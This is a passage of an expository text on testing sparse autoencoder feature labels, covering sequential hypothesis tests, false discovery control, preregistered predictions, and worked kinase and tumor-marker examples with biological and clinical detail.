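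Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests features by ablation instead, and lets the analyst stop at any time. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because an analyst who checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05 has about a 19% chance of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same point about interpretability research generally, where people monitor results and look for counterexamples as they go. It proposes confidence intervals that stay valid however often the analyst checks.

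Khera's method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that a feature has no effect. In a simple version, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly compares ablating the feature with ablating a control. Each time ablating the feature does more damage, the stake grows by half, and each time it does less, the stake halves. If the feature has no effect, both outcomes are equally likely and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the analyst stops. Eight wins in a row would bring the stake to 25.6.

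Testing more candidates requires larger stakes. To report *k* discoveries among *K* candidates at a false discovery rate of α, each of the *k* stakes must reach *K*/(α*k*). Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task where the model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The method found six features at a false discovery rate of 5%, so each stake must have reached at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. At the same rate, a single discovery among 16,384 features would need a stake of 327,680. In the simple version, a feature that wins 90% of its comparisons would typically reach 20, the threshold for a single candidate, after about 10 comparisons and 327,680 after about 43. Searching a whole dictionary therefore takes few additional ablations per feature.

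Five of the six features already had published interpretations that fit the task, which is encouraging. Knockoffs found none on the same data, but this may be weak evidence about their quality. At a target rate of 5%, the formula above must select either no features or at least 20, because the numerator is at least 1. If the task depends on only a few features, that version of the method cannot report them.

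### Comparison with an untrained dictionary

Matching features to a database involves far more comparisons. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures, then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the model's internal activity. They compared the features with 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts, for a total of about 152 million possible pairs. Some features will match a concept by chance, just as the best of many correlations did in the MotifAE study.

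Lu and colleagues set their threshold experimentally, labeling a feature only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. After the language model had learned to predict protein functions, 13.7% of the features passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. If the untrained dictionary's rate approximates the rate at which searching alone produces matches, searching alone could account for about 8% of the labels (1.1/13.7).

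This control tests only whether training the SAE helped to isolate the concepts, whereas Simon and Zou's copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights tests whether the protein model learned them. Neither control can show which reading of a label is correct. Lu and colleagues report that most of their labeled features detect a protein family or domain but fire on only a few residues of each member, so the family and fold readings both remain possible for many of them. They also did not ablate any feature.

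The share of labeled features is also a poor measure of quality. An SAE trained on the ESM-C activity that the model receives as input had labels for 21.3% of its features, but it had dedicated features for only 7 of 69 active-site concepts. The SAE with 13.7% of its features labeled had dedicated features for 19, so someone looking for enzymes would prefer it. An analyst should choose a measure that suits the purpose before comparing SAEs.

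### Registered predictions that failed

Few interpretability researchers register predictions, but two recent projects did and published the predictions that failed. Zhang and colleagues registered a test of their theory of absorption, which predicts the sparsity penalty at which one general feature replaces several specific ones. They took 50 families of related words from the WordNet database and estimated this crossover penalty for each. They predicted less absorption in families with a higher crossover, and measured absorption as the share of a family's words that had the same strongest feature. A Spearman correlation between the two of −0.6 or lower would count as a pass, one above −0.3 would falsify the prediction, and anything in between would count as partial support.

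The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to family size. The share of words with the most common strongest feature is at least a quarter in a family of four and at least a tenth in a family of ten, even if every word has a different strongest feature. The estimated crossover was also higher for small families, because it included the factor *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.33 for four words and 1.11 for ten. So small families scored high on both measures whether or not the theory was right. Running the measure on randomly assigned features before registering the plan would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to do the instrument check.

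They had also committed to publishing a replication whatever the outcome. They then ran it on a different part of the same model and on a larger model, and it failed on both (+0.12 and +0.49). Zhang and colleagues admit that they cannot fully determine whether the measure is bad or the theory doesn't transfer to real SAEs. This is Duhem's problem again, but because they had registered the criterion, they could not treat the result as a success.

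Next, they developed a different measure, based on the directions in the dictionary and adjusted for family size. They chose the measure's details using the original families, froze them, and tested the measure on new families. The correlations were −0.605 over 75 families in one layer and −0.914 over 41 families in another. Randomly regrouping the words almost never produced correlations as strong. This is good evidence for the new measure. Because the first plan was public, readers know that this measure was the second attempt.

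Li and Sreedhar (2026) kept a more complete record in *Natural Ungrokking*. They studied small language models that learn a rule during training and later stop following it, such as the rule that "she" follows a girl's name. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named seven results that would count decisively against parts of their account, and two of them occurred.

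The unscored predictions result from two conditions that Li and Sreedhar set in advance. They would use their internal measure of the rule's strength for a run only if it reached at least 0.5 nats at some point in that run. They also would not score the effect of editing the training data on the rule if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. In one experiment the rule disappeared as predicted, but they left the prediction unscored under the second condition because the edit had damaged two other abilities in two of three runs.

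Researchers who added such conditions after the test could easily use them as an excuse to discard failures. Here, predictions sometimes counted as failed even when the instrument was at fault. A theory about how often a rule must appear in the training data failed both of its numerical predictions, and Li and Sreedhar later found that their counting program had recorded no girls' names in the web text. They still counted the predictions as failures, which was right under their own rules.

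The 42 predictions differ greatly in risk, so treating the 22 passes as a score of 22 out of 42 for the account would be misleading. One prediction was that the rule would weaken steadily as the researchers removed more of its support. Four data points would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24, so this success is moderate evidence. A list of predictions would be more informative if it gave a likelihood ratio for each.

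### Exploring on one set of data and testing on another

The usual objection to setting thresholds before the test is that it stifles exploration. Researchers often don't know what to look for until they have seen the data, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts. The residue-type filter in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* came from looking back at results, and a strict plan might have prevented it.

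But researchers need to commit to thresholds in advance only for the data used in the final test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, for example, chose features on one part of its text data and tested them on another. Every tested feature had passed an enrichment threshold, but the paper did not report this as a finding, because it had used the threshold to choose the features.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built their pipeline, HypotheSAEs, on this separation. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, is the source of the headline example described earlier. They applied the pipeline to news headlines and clicks, restaurant reviews and star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. For the headlines, they used about 8,800 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the final test. The pipeline proposed 20 labels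 per data set. A language model then annotated the held-out texts for each label, and a label counted as significant if its *p*-value in a joint regression was below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20.

Of the 60 labels, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. Chance would lead about 0.15 labels to pass. This is strong evidence that SAE features are a good source of hypotheses, and the 15 failures show that the test could rule labels out.

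Movva and colleagues also prove a useful limit on how much a label can lose relative to its feature. Let the separation be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation for the label differs from the separation for the feature by at most

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(P_0,\ P_0')}$$

where *P*₀ and *P*₀′ are the shares of texts in which the feature is silent and the concept is absent. If precision and recall are both 0.8 and each share is 0.9, δ is 0.22. A feature with a separation of 0.15 could then have a label with no separation at all. The significant headline labels had separations of only 0.09 to 0.26 in either direction, so even a fairly accurate label guarantees little, and the held-out test does most of the work.

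The pipeline sets no minimum effect size, which leaves it open to Meehl's criticism. For example, headlines that mention photography or images got more clicks, with a separation of 0.26. But this label alone ranked headlines barely better than chance (0.51, where chance is 0.5), probably because few headlines fit it, and an editor might reasonably ignore it. Preregistering a minimum would have separated useful labels from those that were only statistically significant.

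Splitting the data is harder for proteins because a random split puts close relatives on both sides, so a label that holds only for one family can pass the test. The analyst should assign whole families to one side or the other. Rare sites may leave too few examples for any split, as with the nine HRD motifs on which the Boltz-1 histidine feature fired. The analyst can then use all the existing data for exploration, since the laboratory experiment will produce new data. In that case, the analyst has to complete the plan before the first protein is assayed and give a date and a reason for any later change, as Zhang and colleagues did in the amendments they published with their original plan.

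## A kinase label and a tumor label turned into numerical predictions

Suppose a feature of a protein language model has the label "binds kinase active site", and a feature of a tissue-image model has the label "tumor marker". To turn either label into a prediction that could prove false, an analyst has to rule out all but one of its possible meanings and commit to numbers for that one. The activations, probabilities and test results given for these two features are hypothetical, but the biology and the published measurements are real.

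### Why pseudokinases come first

Ordinary active kinases fit all six readings of the kinase label, so the analyst starts with pseudokinases. *Black Sheep* (Murphy, Jura and Mace, 2026) reports that these make up about 10–12% of protein kinases in most eukaryotes, but only 3% in baker's yeast and more than a third in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. A feature that tracks only the kinase fold would therefore look like a good detector of active kinases in human proteins, with about 90% precision, but its precision in the parasite would be below 67%.

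Biologists classify a protein as a pseudokinase if its sequence lacks at least one of three residues: a lysine that positions ATP, the aspartate of the HRD motif, or another aspartate that holds magnesium. This rule predicts ATP binding poorly. *Nucleotide-binding mechanisms in pseudokinases* (Hammarén, Virtanen and Silvennoinen, 2016) cites a survey in which 13 of 31 pseudokinases still bound ATP or a similar nucleotide. One reason is that the two aspartates mainly serve catalysis, and a kinase can lose either and still hold ATP. Another is that ATP often helps a pseudokinase keep its shape. FAM20A, for example, holds ATP back to front and transfers no phosphate, but it activates a related enzyme that does.

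The three residues do not reliably predict ATP binding. ROR2 has all three, but a bulky side chain fills its pocket, so it cannot bind ATP. The WNK kinases lack the usual lysine but are still active, because a lysine on a neighboring strand serves the same function. The analyst should therefore choose the test proteins by measured ATP binding, although some of those measurements are disputed. Biochemists long thought that ROR1 did not bind ATP, but *Recent insights into the therapeutic strategies targeting the pseudokinase PTK7 in cancer* mentions later work that found it does.

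### Five tests of the six readings

The analyst writes down five tests and what counts as passing each:

1. **Pseudokinase panel.** The feature fires on at least four of five pseudokinases that bind ATP (HER3, ILK, STRADα and the pseudokinase domains of JAK2 and TYK2) and on at most one of five that do not (ROR2, VRK3, BIR2, ROP2 and MviN). JAK2 and TYK2 also contain an active kinase domain, so the model gets only the pseudokinase part.
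2. **Other ATP binders.** The feature is silent on at least nine of ten proteins that bind ATP but are not kinases, such as RecA.
3. **Catalytic mutant.** Replacing the HRD aspartate of an active kinase changes the activation by less than 20%.
4. **Affinity series.** Across variants of one kinase, activation rises with measured ATP affinity.
5. **Ablation.** Removing the feature raises the loss most at the residues that line the ATP pocket.

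The analyst estimates the probability of passing under each reading. If the pocket reading is true and the feature responds correctly to 90% of proteins, it meets each half of the panel criterion 92% of the time and both halves 84% of the time. The analyst rounds this down to 80% to allow for mistakes in the binding data. No estimate goes below 5%, because a model may represent some of these proteins badly.

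Suppose the feature passes all five tests. All readings start at a weight of 16.7%. After each test, the analyst multiplies each reading's weight by that reading's probability of passing, then rescales the weights to total 100%. Each cell gives the probability of passing, followed by the weight after the test.

| Reading | Panel | Other ATP binders | Mutant | Affinities | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
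| Histidine | 0.05 → 2.9% | 0.9 → 5.0% | 0.9 → 5.6% | 0.05 → 0.5% | 0.05 → under 0.1% |
| Fold | 0.05 → 2.9% | 0.9 → 5.0% | 0.9 → 5.6% | 0.1 → 1.0% | 0.1 → 0.2% |
| Pocket | 0.8 → 45.7% | 0.05 → 4.5% | 0.9 → 5.0% | 0.2 → 1.8% | 0.7 → 2.0% |
| Competence | 0.05 → 2.9% | 0.9 → 5.0% | 0.3 → 1.9% | 0.1 → 0.3% | 0.1 → under 0.1% |
| Affinity | 0.6 → 34.3% | 0.9 → 60.3% | 0.8 → 59.6% | 0.8 → 84.5% | 0.7 → 94.0% |
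| Family | 0.2 → 11.4% | 0.9 → 20.1% | 0.9 → 22.4% | 0.3 → 11.9% | 0.2 → 3.8% |

The affinity reading gets only 0.6 on the panel because TYK2's pseudokinase domain binds ATP roughly ten times more weakly than HER3 does, and might not reach the firing threshold. The family reading gets 0.2 because pseudokinases that still bind ATP may also resemble ordinary kinases more closely. The competence reading gets a 0.3 chance on the mutant because the model could infer from the rest of the sequence that the protein is an active kinase, and keep the feature on.

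The choice of mutation also matters, because removing the aspartate separates catalysis from binding, but removing the lysine might not. HER3 and several other pseudokinases seem to need the lysine to hold ATP. *Plasmodium pseudo-Tyrosine Kinase-like binds PP1 and SERA5* provides a precedent for altering the magnesium-binding motif, reporting a parasite pseudokinase that still bound ATP after the change.

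The mutant test hardly changes the weights, because the panel had already removed most of the weight from the competence reading. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final weights, so the analyst can start with the tests that take the least effort and stop when no remaining test could change the decision.

### The affinity data that exist

The affinity series is the hardest of the five tests to carry out with public data, because the large data sets measure the binding of drugs, not ATP. Mills, Hug and colleagues (2026), in *Polypharmacology is an enduring and nearly universal property of kinase inhibitors*, tested 192 inhibitors against 468 targets, 59 of them mutant kinases. Their affinities agreed well with other biochemical measurements where these existed (r = 0.91). An older set, which *Decoding kinase-adverse event associations for small molecule kinase inhibitors* uses, covers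 442 kinases and includes named mutants of the cancer-related receptor EGFR. These data are excellent for testing whether a feature tracks how tightly a pocket binds a particular drug, but they cannot replace ATP affinities, because a mutation can weaken drug binding without weakening ATP binding.

Hammarén and colleagues list dissociation constants for ATP from about 1 micromolar for HER3 to about 1 millimolar for CASK. The thousandfold range is useful, but the values are given only to the nearest order of magnitude, different laboratories obtained them by different methods, and the proteins differ in much more than affinity. Variants of protein kinase A with changes in the glycine-rich loop that weaken ATP binding would make a cleaner series.

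### How much the 94% depends on assumptions

Equal starting weights are generous to the affinity reading, because the model never receives affinity values in training. A skeptical biochemist might start that reading at 2% and split the rest equally among the others. The same five results would then raise it to 62%.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, under each reading, passing one test doesn't make the feature more likely to pass another. That assumption is doubtful for the family reading. If tight binders generally resemble the kinase family more closely than weak binders do, a family feature that passes the panel will probably pass the affinity series too, and the residues lining the pocket may be among the most typical of the family. If its chances of passing the affinity series and the ablation are therefore 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, the affinity reading ends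 at 74% with equal starting weights. With the skeptical starting weights, it ends at 23%, and the family reading leads with 72%.

The correct reading may be one that nobody has listed. Suppose a seventh, unknown reading has the same prior probability as the other six and gives each test result a 50% probability. Its final probability is then 11%, and affinity's falls from 94% to 84%. The analyst can't design a test for an unknown reading, but its possible existence is a reason not to report 94% as the probability that the label is right.

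The choice between affinity and family is therefore much less settled than it appears from the table, and it is the one the laboratory experiment should address.

### The written prediction

On the invented Hill curve fitted earlier, activations of 7.2 and 4 correspond to dissociation constants of 37 and 333 micromolar, a ninefold difference. The analyst extends the curve from variants of one kinase to other kinases and writes:

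> Twenty kinases with activations near 7.2 will bind ATP nine times as tightly, on average, as 20 kinases with activations near 4. Nobody has measured the ATP affinity of any of these kinases, and the two groups resemble the kinase family equally closely. The assay is isothermal titration calorimetry at 25 °C with 10 millimolar magnesium. The prediction succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 3, fails if it lies entirely below 3, and is inconclusive otherwise.

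Isothermal titration calorimetry measures the heat that a protein absorbs or releases as it binds ATP. Hammarén and colleagues recommend such methods because they need no fluorescent tag, which could alter the binding. The prediction must include the magnesium concentration because magnesium helps most kinases bind ATP but inhibits binding in CASK.

If the dissociation constants within each group typically vary by a factor of four, the prediction has an 81% chance of succeeding when the true ratio is nine. It has an 81% chance of failing when the true ratio is one, the value the family reading implies for groups matched on family resemblance. Even if imperfect matching left a twofold difference under the family reading, the prediction would have only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding, so a success would favor the affinity reading by a factor of about 160.

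### What "tumor marker" can mean

The word "marker" in the tumor label is ambiguous. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) defines a diagnostic biomarker as one used to detect or confirm a disease or identify a subtype of it. The group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a prognostic biomarker as one that indicates how likely a clinical event, such as a relapse, is in people who already have the disease. It defines a predictive biomarker as one that identifies people who are more likely than similar people without the biomarker to benefit from a treatment or be harmed by it.

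Each definition requires a different comparison. A diagnostic claim compares people with and without a tumor, while a prognostic claim compares patients who all have tumors and follows them over time. A predictive claim also requires comparing patients who received the treatment with patients who did not. Suppose a drug cuts the relapse rate from 40% to 30% in patients with the marker and from 20% to 10% in those without it. The marker is prognostic, because untreated patients who have it relapse more often. Whether it is predictive depends on the scale. The drug lowers the relapse rate by ten percentage points in both groups, but it prevents a quarter of relapses in patients with the marker and half in those without it. Whoever makes the forecast therefore has to state the scale in advance.

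The tumor prediction also needs a rule for combining results from image patches into a result for each patient. In *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*, Tamura, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score each slide by a feature's highest activation on any of its patches. They then pick the feature that best separates slides with tumors from slides without. Using the highest activation makes sense when a metastasis fills only a tiny part of a slide, but it means that even rare errors can produce many false positives. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) cut their slides into about 13,000 patches each. If a feature fired wrongly on one patch in 10,000, independently from patch to patch, it would mark about 73% of tumor-free slides of that size as positive.

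### Rival readings and near-miss tissue

A feature can also separate tumor slides from normal ones without responding specifically to tumor cells. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review, points out that researchers often evaluate tissue models on tumor-centered tasks, though doctors also need them to distinguish cancer from benign, inflamed and precancerous tissue. Those tissues can resemble cancer, so they are useful for testing the tumor label.

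| Rival reading | Near-miss tissue | Measurement that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell density | Normal lymph node, packed with small cells | Nuclei per square millimeter |
| Proliferation | Normal intestinal crypts, where cells divide quickly | Share of cells that stain for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells |
| Inflammation | Benign tissue with chronic inflammation | Immune cells per square millimeter |
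| Epithelium (the cell layer that lines ducts and organs) | Normal breast ducts | A pathologist's outlines of benign and malignant epithelium |
| Stain, scanner or hospital | Normal tissue from the hospital that supplied most of the tumors | Activation on two scans of the same tissue, and on tumor and normal tissue within one hospital |

To test density, proliferation or inflammation as a rival explanation, the analyst compares activation in tumor and benign tissue that have equal values of that measurement. If the difference in activation disappears, that rival explanation accounts for the label. The penalty for rival cell types in Vilars and colleagues' BioScore does something similar.

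A feature labeled "tumor" could plausibly be tracking inflammation instead. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le and colleagues (2024) found individual features that correlated strongly with counts of plasma cells and lymphocytes. They did not find such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs.

The study by Kim and colleagues shows why the epithelium reading is easy to miss. They trained an SAE with 40,960 features on the pathology model Virchow2, using more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. They then removed the five features that most influenced a classifier that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. This changed the classifier's output from "tumor" to "normal" on more than 80% of 1,000 patches it had classified as tumor. The result is strong evidence that the classifier depends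 on a few features, but it doesn't establish what those features represent.

Pathologists described the most influential feature as large tumor cells. Across 18,582 tissue spots from four patients, its activation correlated most strongly with the gene PIGR (r = 0.49), and the other correlated genes included markers of epithelial cells. A healthy lymph node contains practically no epithelium, so the labels "tumor" and "epithelium" lead to nearly the same predictions in lymph nodes. Testing the feature on normal breast ducts, which are epithelial but not cancerous, would distinguish the two labels. The next most influential feature responded to a mixture of tumor cells and lymphocytes and correlated with a marker of B cells, so inflammation may account for part of its activation.

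Kim and colleagues also raised each feature's activation and used an image generator to show the result. For the leading feature, the images filled with tumor cells. This method helps pathologists notice subtle patterns, but it is weak evidence against a rival interpretation, because the generator was trained on real patches and may also add whatever usually accompanies the feature.

### Hospitals, stains and scanners

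Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and image models pick up the differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centers. For each patch, they found the 50 patches that the model represented most similarly, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. A ratio below 1 means that more of these neighbors shared the center than the cancer type. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74, a simple classifier identified the center with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

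*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 20 models and 34 centers and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reported in 2026 that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. It also described a classifier that labeled a malignant patch normal with high confidence because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

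This is evidence about what the models represent, but a classifier need not use everything they represent. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) reports that ten models still detected tumors well in whole slides when the center or scanner changed, but their performance clearly dropped when they had to classify the tissue in single patches. SAE features in these studies also describe patches, so the patch-level result is more relevant to feature labels.

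A feature that detects a hospital could be labeled a tumor feature. Suppose hospital A supplies 800 of 1,000 tumor patches and 200 of 1,000 normal ones, and a feature fires on every patch from hospital A and no others. As a tumor detector, it has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8, but within any one hospital it doesn't distinguish tumor from normal tissue. The analyst can find this out in minutes if the data include each slide's hospital.

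Kim and colleagues deliberately created a similar shortcut by training a tumor classifier on images in which tissue folds occurred mostly with normal tissue. When they tested it on images in which folds occurred with tumors, the share of tumors it detected fell from 99% to 61%. Setting five features related to folds to zero raised that share to 95% without retraining. The repair is impressive, but the researchers already knew which artifact to look for.

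Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) found in *EXPOSE* that scanner differences are harder to isolate. They had matched images of prostate tissue from two scanning setups and ranked 3,840 SAE features by how well they distinguished the two setups. Many of the top features responded to the same tissue regions in both images, so a feature may respond to tissue while how strongly it responds depends on the scanner. If a feature's activation on a tumor were 2.3 in one scan and 1.8 in the other, a threshold of 2 would detect the tumor only in the first scan.

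Witte and colleagues then predicted which patients would relapse within five years. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient who relapses above one who doesn't. Zeroing the 256 features most typical of one scanning setup raised the AUC only from 0.693 to 0.696 on familiar setups and from 0.609 to 0.610 on unfamiliar ones. Zeroing 3,500 features gave 0.692 and 0.622. The relapse classifier therefore seems to have relied little on the scanner features, and removing them doesn't fix poor performance on new kinds of slides.

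### Passing as a diagnostic marker and failing as a prognostic one

With these rivals in mind, the analyst can write a diagnostic forecast:

> The test uses breast tissue from three hospitals that supplied no images for the model, the SAE or the label. Each hospital provides 100 tumor patches and 100 patches of inflamed benign ducts, with one patch per patient. At every hospital, the feature's activation will exceed 2 on at least 85 tumor patches and at most 10 benign patches. The prediction is refuted if, at any hospital, the activation exceeds 2 on fewer than 75 tumor patches or more than 20 benign patches. Any result between these thresholds is inconclusive.

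The inflamed ducts test both the epithelium and inflammation readings. Scoring each hospital separately prevents differences between hospitals from being mistaken for differences between tissues.

Suppose the feature passes easily, firing on 95% of tumor patches and 5% of benign ones. The analyst then tries it as a prognostic marker in 200 patients with breast tumors. It fires on the tumors of 190 patients, of whom 57 relapse, and does not fire on the tumors of the other 10, of whom 3 relapse. The relapse rate is 30% in both groups, so the feature does not help predict relapse in these patients. Firing on nearly every tumor makes it a good diagnostic marker, but also leaves very few patients in the comparison group.

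The sample size shows how severe this problem is. To detect a marker with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

$$\text{relapses} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{p\,(1-p)\,(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

where *p* is the share of patients with the marker. HR is the hazard ratio, or how many times as fast relapses occur in patients with the marker. For a hazard ratio of 1.5, the study needs 191 relapses if the feature fires in half of the patients and 1,004 if it fires in 95%. With 30% of patients relapsing, that means about 640 or 3,350 patients. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* (2026) reports results for 847 patients in its main cohort and 613 in another. The main cohort would be large enough for a feature that splits patients evenly if 30% of them relapsed, but neither cohort could test one that fires on almost every tumor.

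The analyst could raise the threshold until half of the tumors pass it. The claim would then be about how strongly a tumor activates the feature, and it would need its own forecast, with the new cutoff fixed in advance.

Published results show a similar gap between detection and prognosis. Tamura and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.999 for detecting metastases with a conventional classifier on the pathology model UNI, while Witte and colleagues' relapse classifiers scored near 0.69. The comparison is loose because the tissues and data differ, but detecting tumors well doesn't imply predicting their course well.

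A tumor label supports predictive claims even less directly. Kim and colleagues found a feature for tumor cells that bulge into the hollow of a gland. Across 530 lung cancer patients, its activation correlated (r = 0.33) with EGFR mutations, which doctors use to choose a drug. But the feature accounts for only about 11% of the variation in mutation status, and nobody has compared its activation with patients' responses to the drug.

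In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a therapy that gives patients extra immune cells. They raised ten lymphocyte features in images from 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model predicted lower risk. (With 76 patients per group, the test statistic they report corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.0005, not the published 4 × 10⁻³¹.) The result shows how the survival model uses those features. Patients with many lymphocytes may live longer for reasons that adding lymphocytes would not reproduce, so testing the therapy requires comparing treated and untreated patients, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

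### What each check requires

| Requirement | Kinase label | Tumor label |
|---|---|---|
| The model and ordinary inputs | Other ATP binders, catalytic mutant, ablation | Ablation, artificial changes of stain color |
| Existing measurements or annotations | Pseudokinase panel, affinity series | Density, inflammation, epithelium, hospital, matched scans |
| New laboratory work | ATP affinity of unmeasured kinases | Ki-67 staining, if no stained sections exist |
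| Patients | None | Follow-up for prognosis; treated and untreated patients, ideally randomized, for a predictive claim |

The kinase label is much easier to test. An analyst can change one residue, run the model on the new sequence within seconds, and have a laboratory make the same protein. Nobody can remove only the inflammation from a piece of tumor, so testing the tumor label depends more on naturally occurring near misses and statistical adjustment. But pathology has large archives of annotated slides, while measurements of ATP affinity are scarce.

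Some ambiguity would remain even if both features passed every test. A successful calorimetry experiment would not show whether the kinase feature tracks affinity for ATP in particular or for nucleotides generally. The protein ADCK3, for instance, prefers ADP, which has one phosphate fewer. The experiment also would not settle whether SelO has a "kinase active site". SelO has a kinase fold and binds ATP, but it attaches AMP to other proteins instead of a phosphate, so the answer depends partly on how the term is defined.

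The annotations for the tumor feature are uncertain. Tamura and colleagues used prostate slides from two hospitals. One hospital's annotations separate glands from the supporting tissue, while the other's cancer regions include both. A feature that fires only on malignant glands would therefore have lower recall at the second hospital, even if it behaved identically on both sets of slides. The analyst would have to decide whether "tumor" includes the supporting tissue before scoring the feature on either set.
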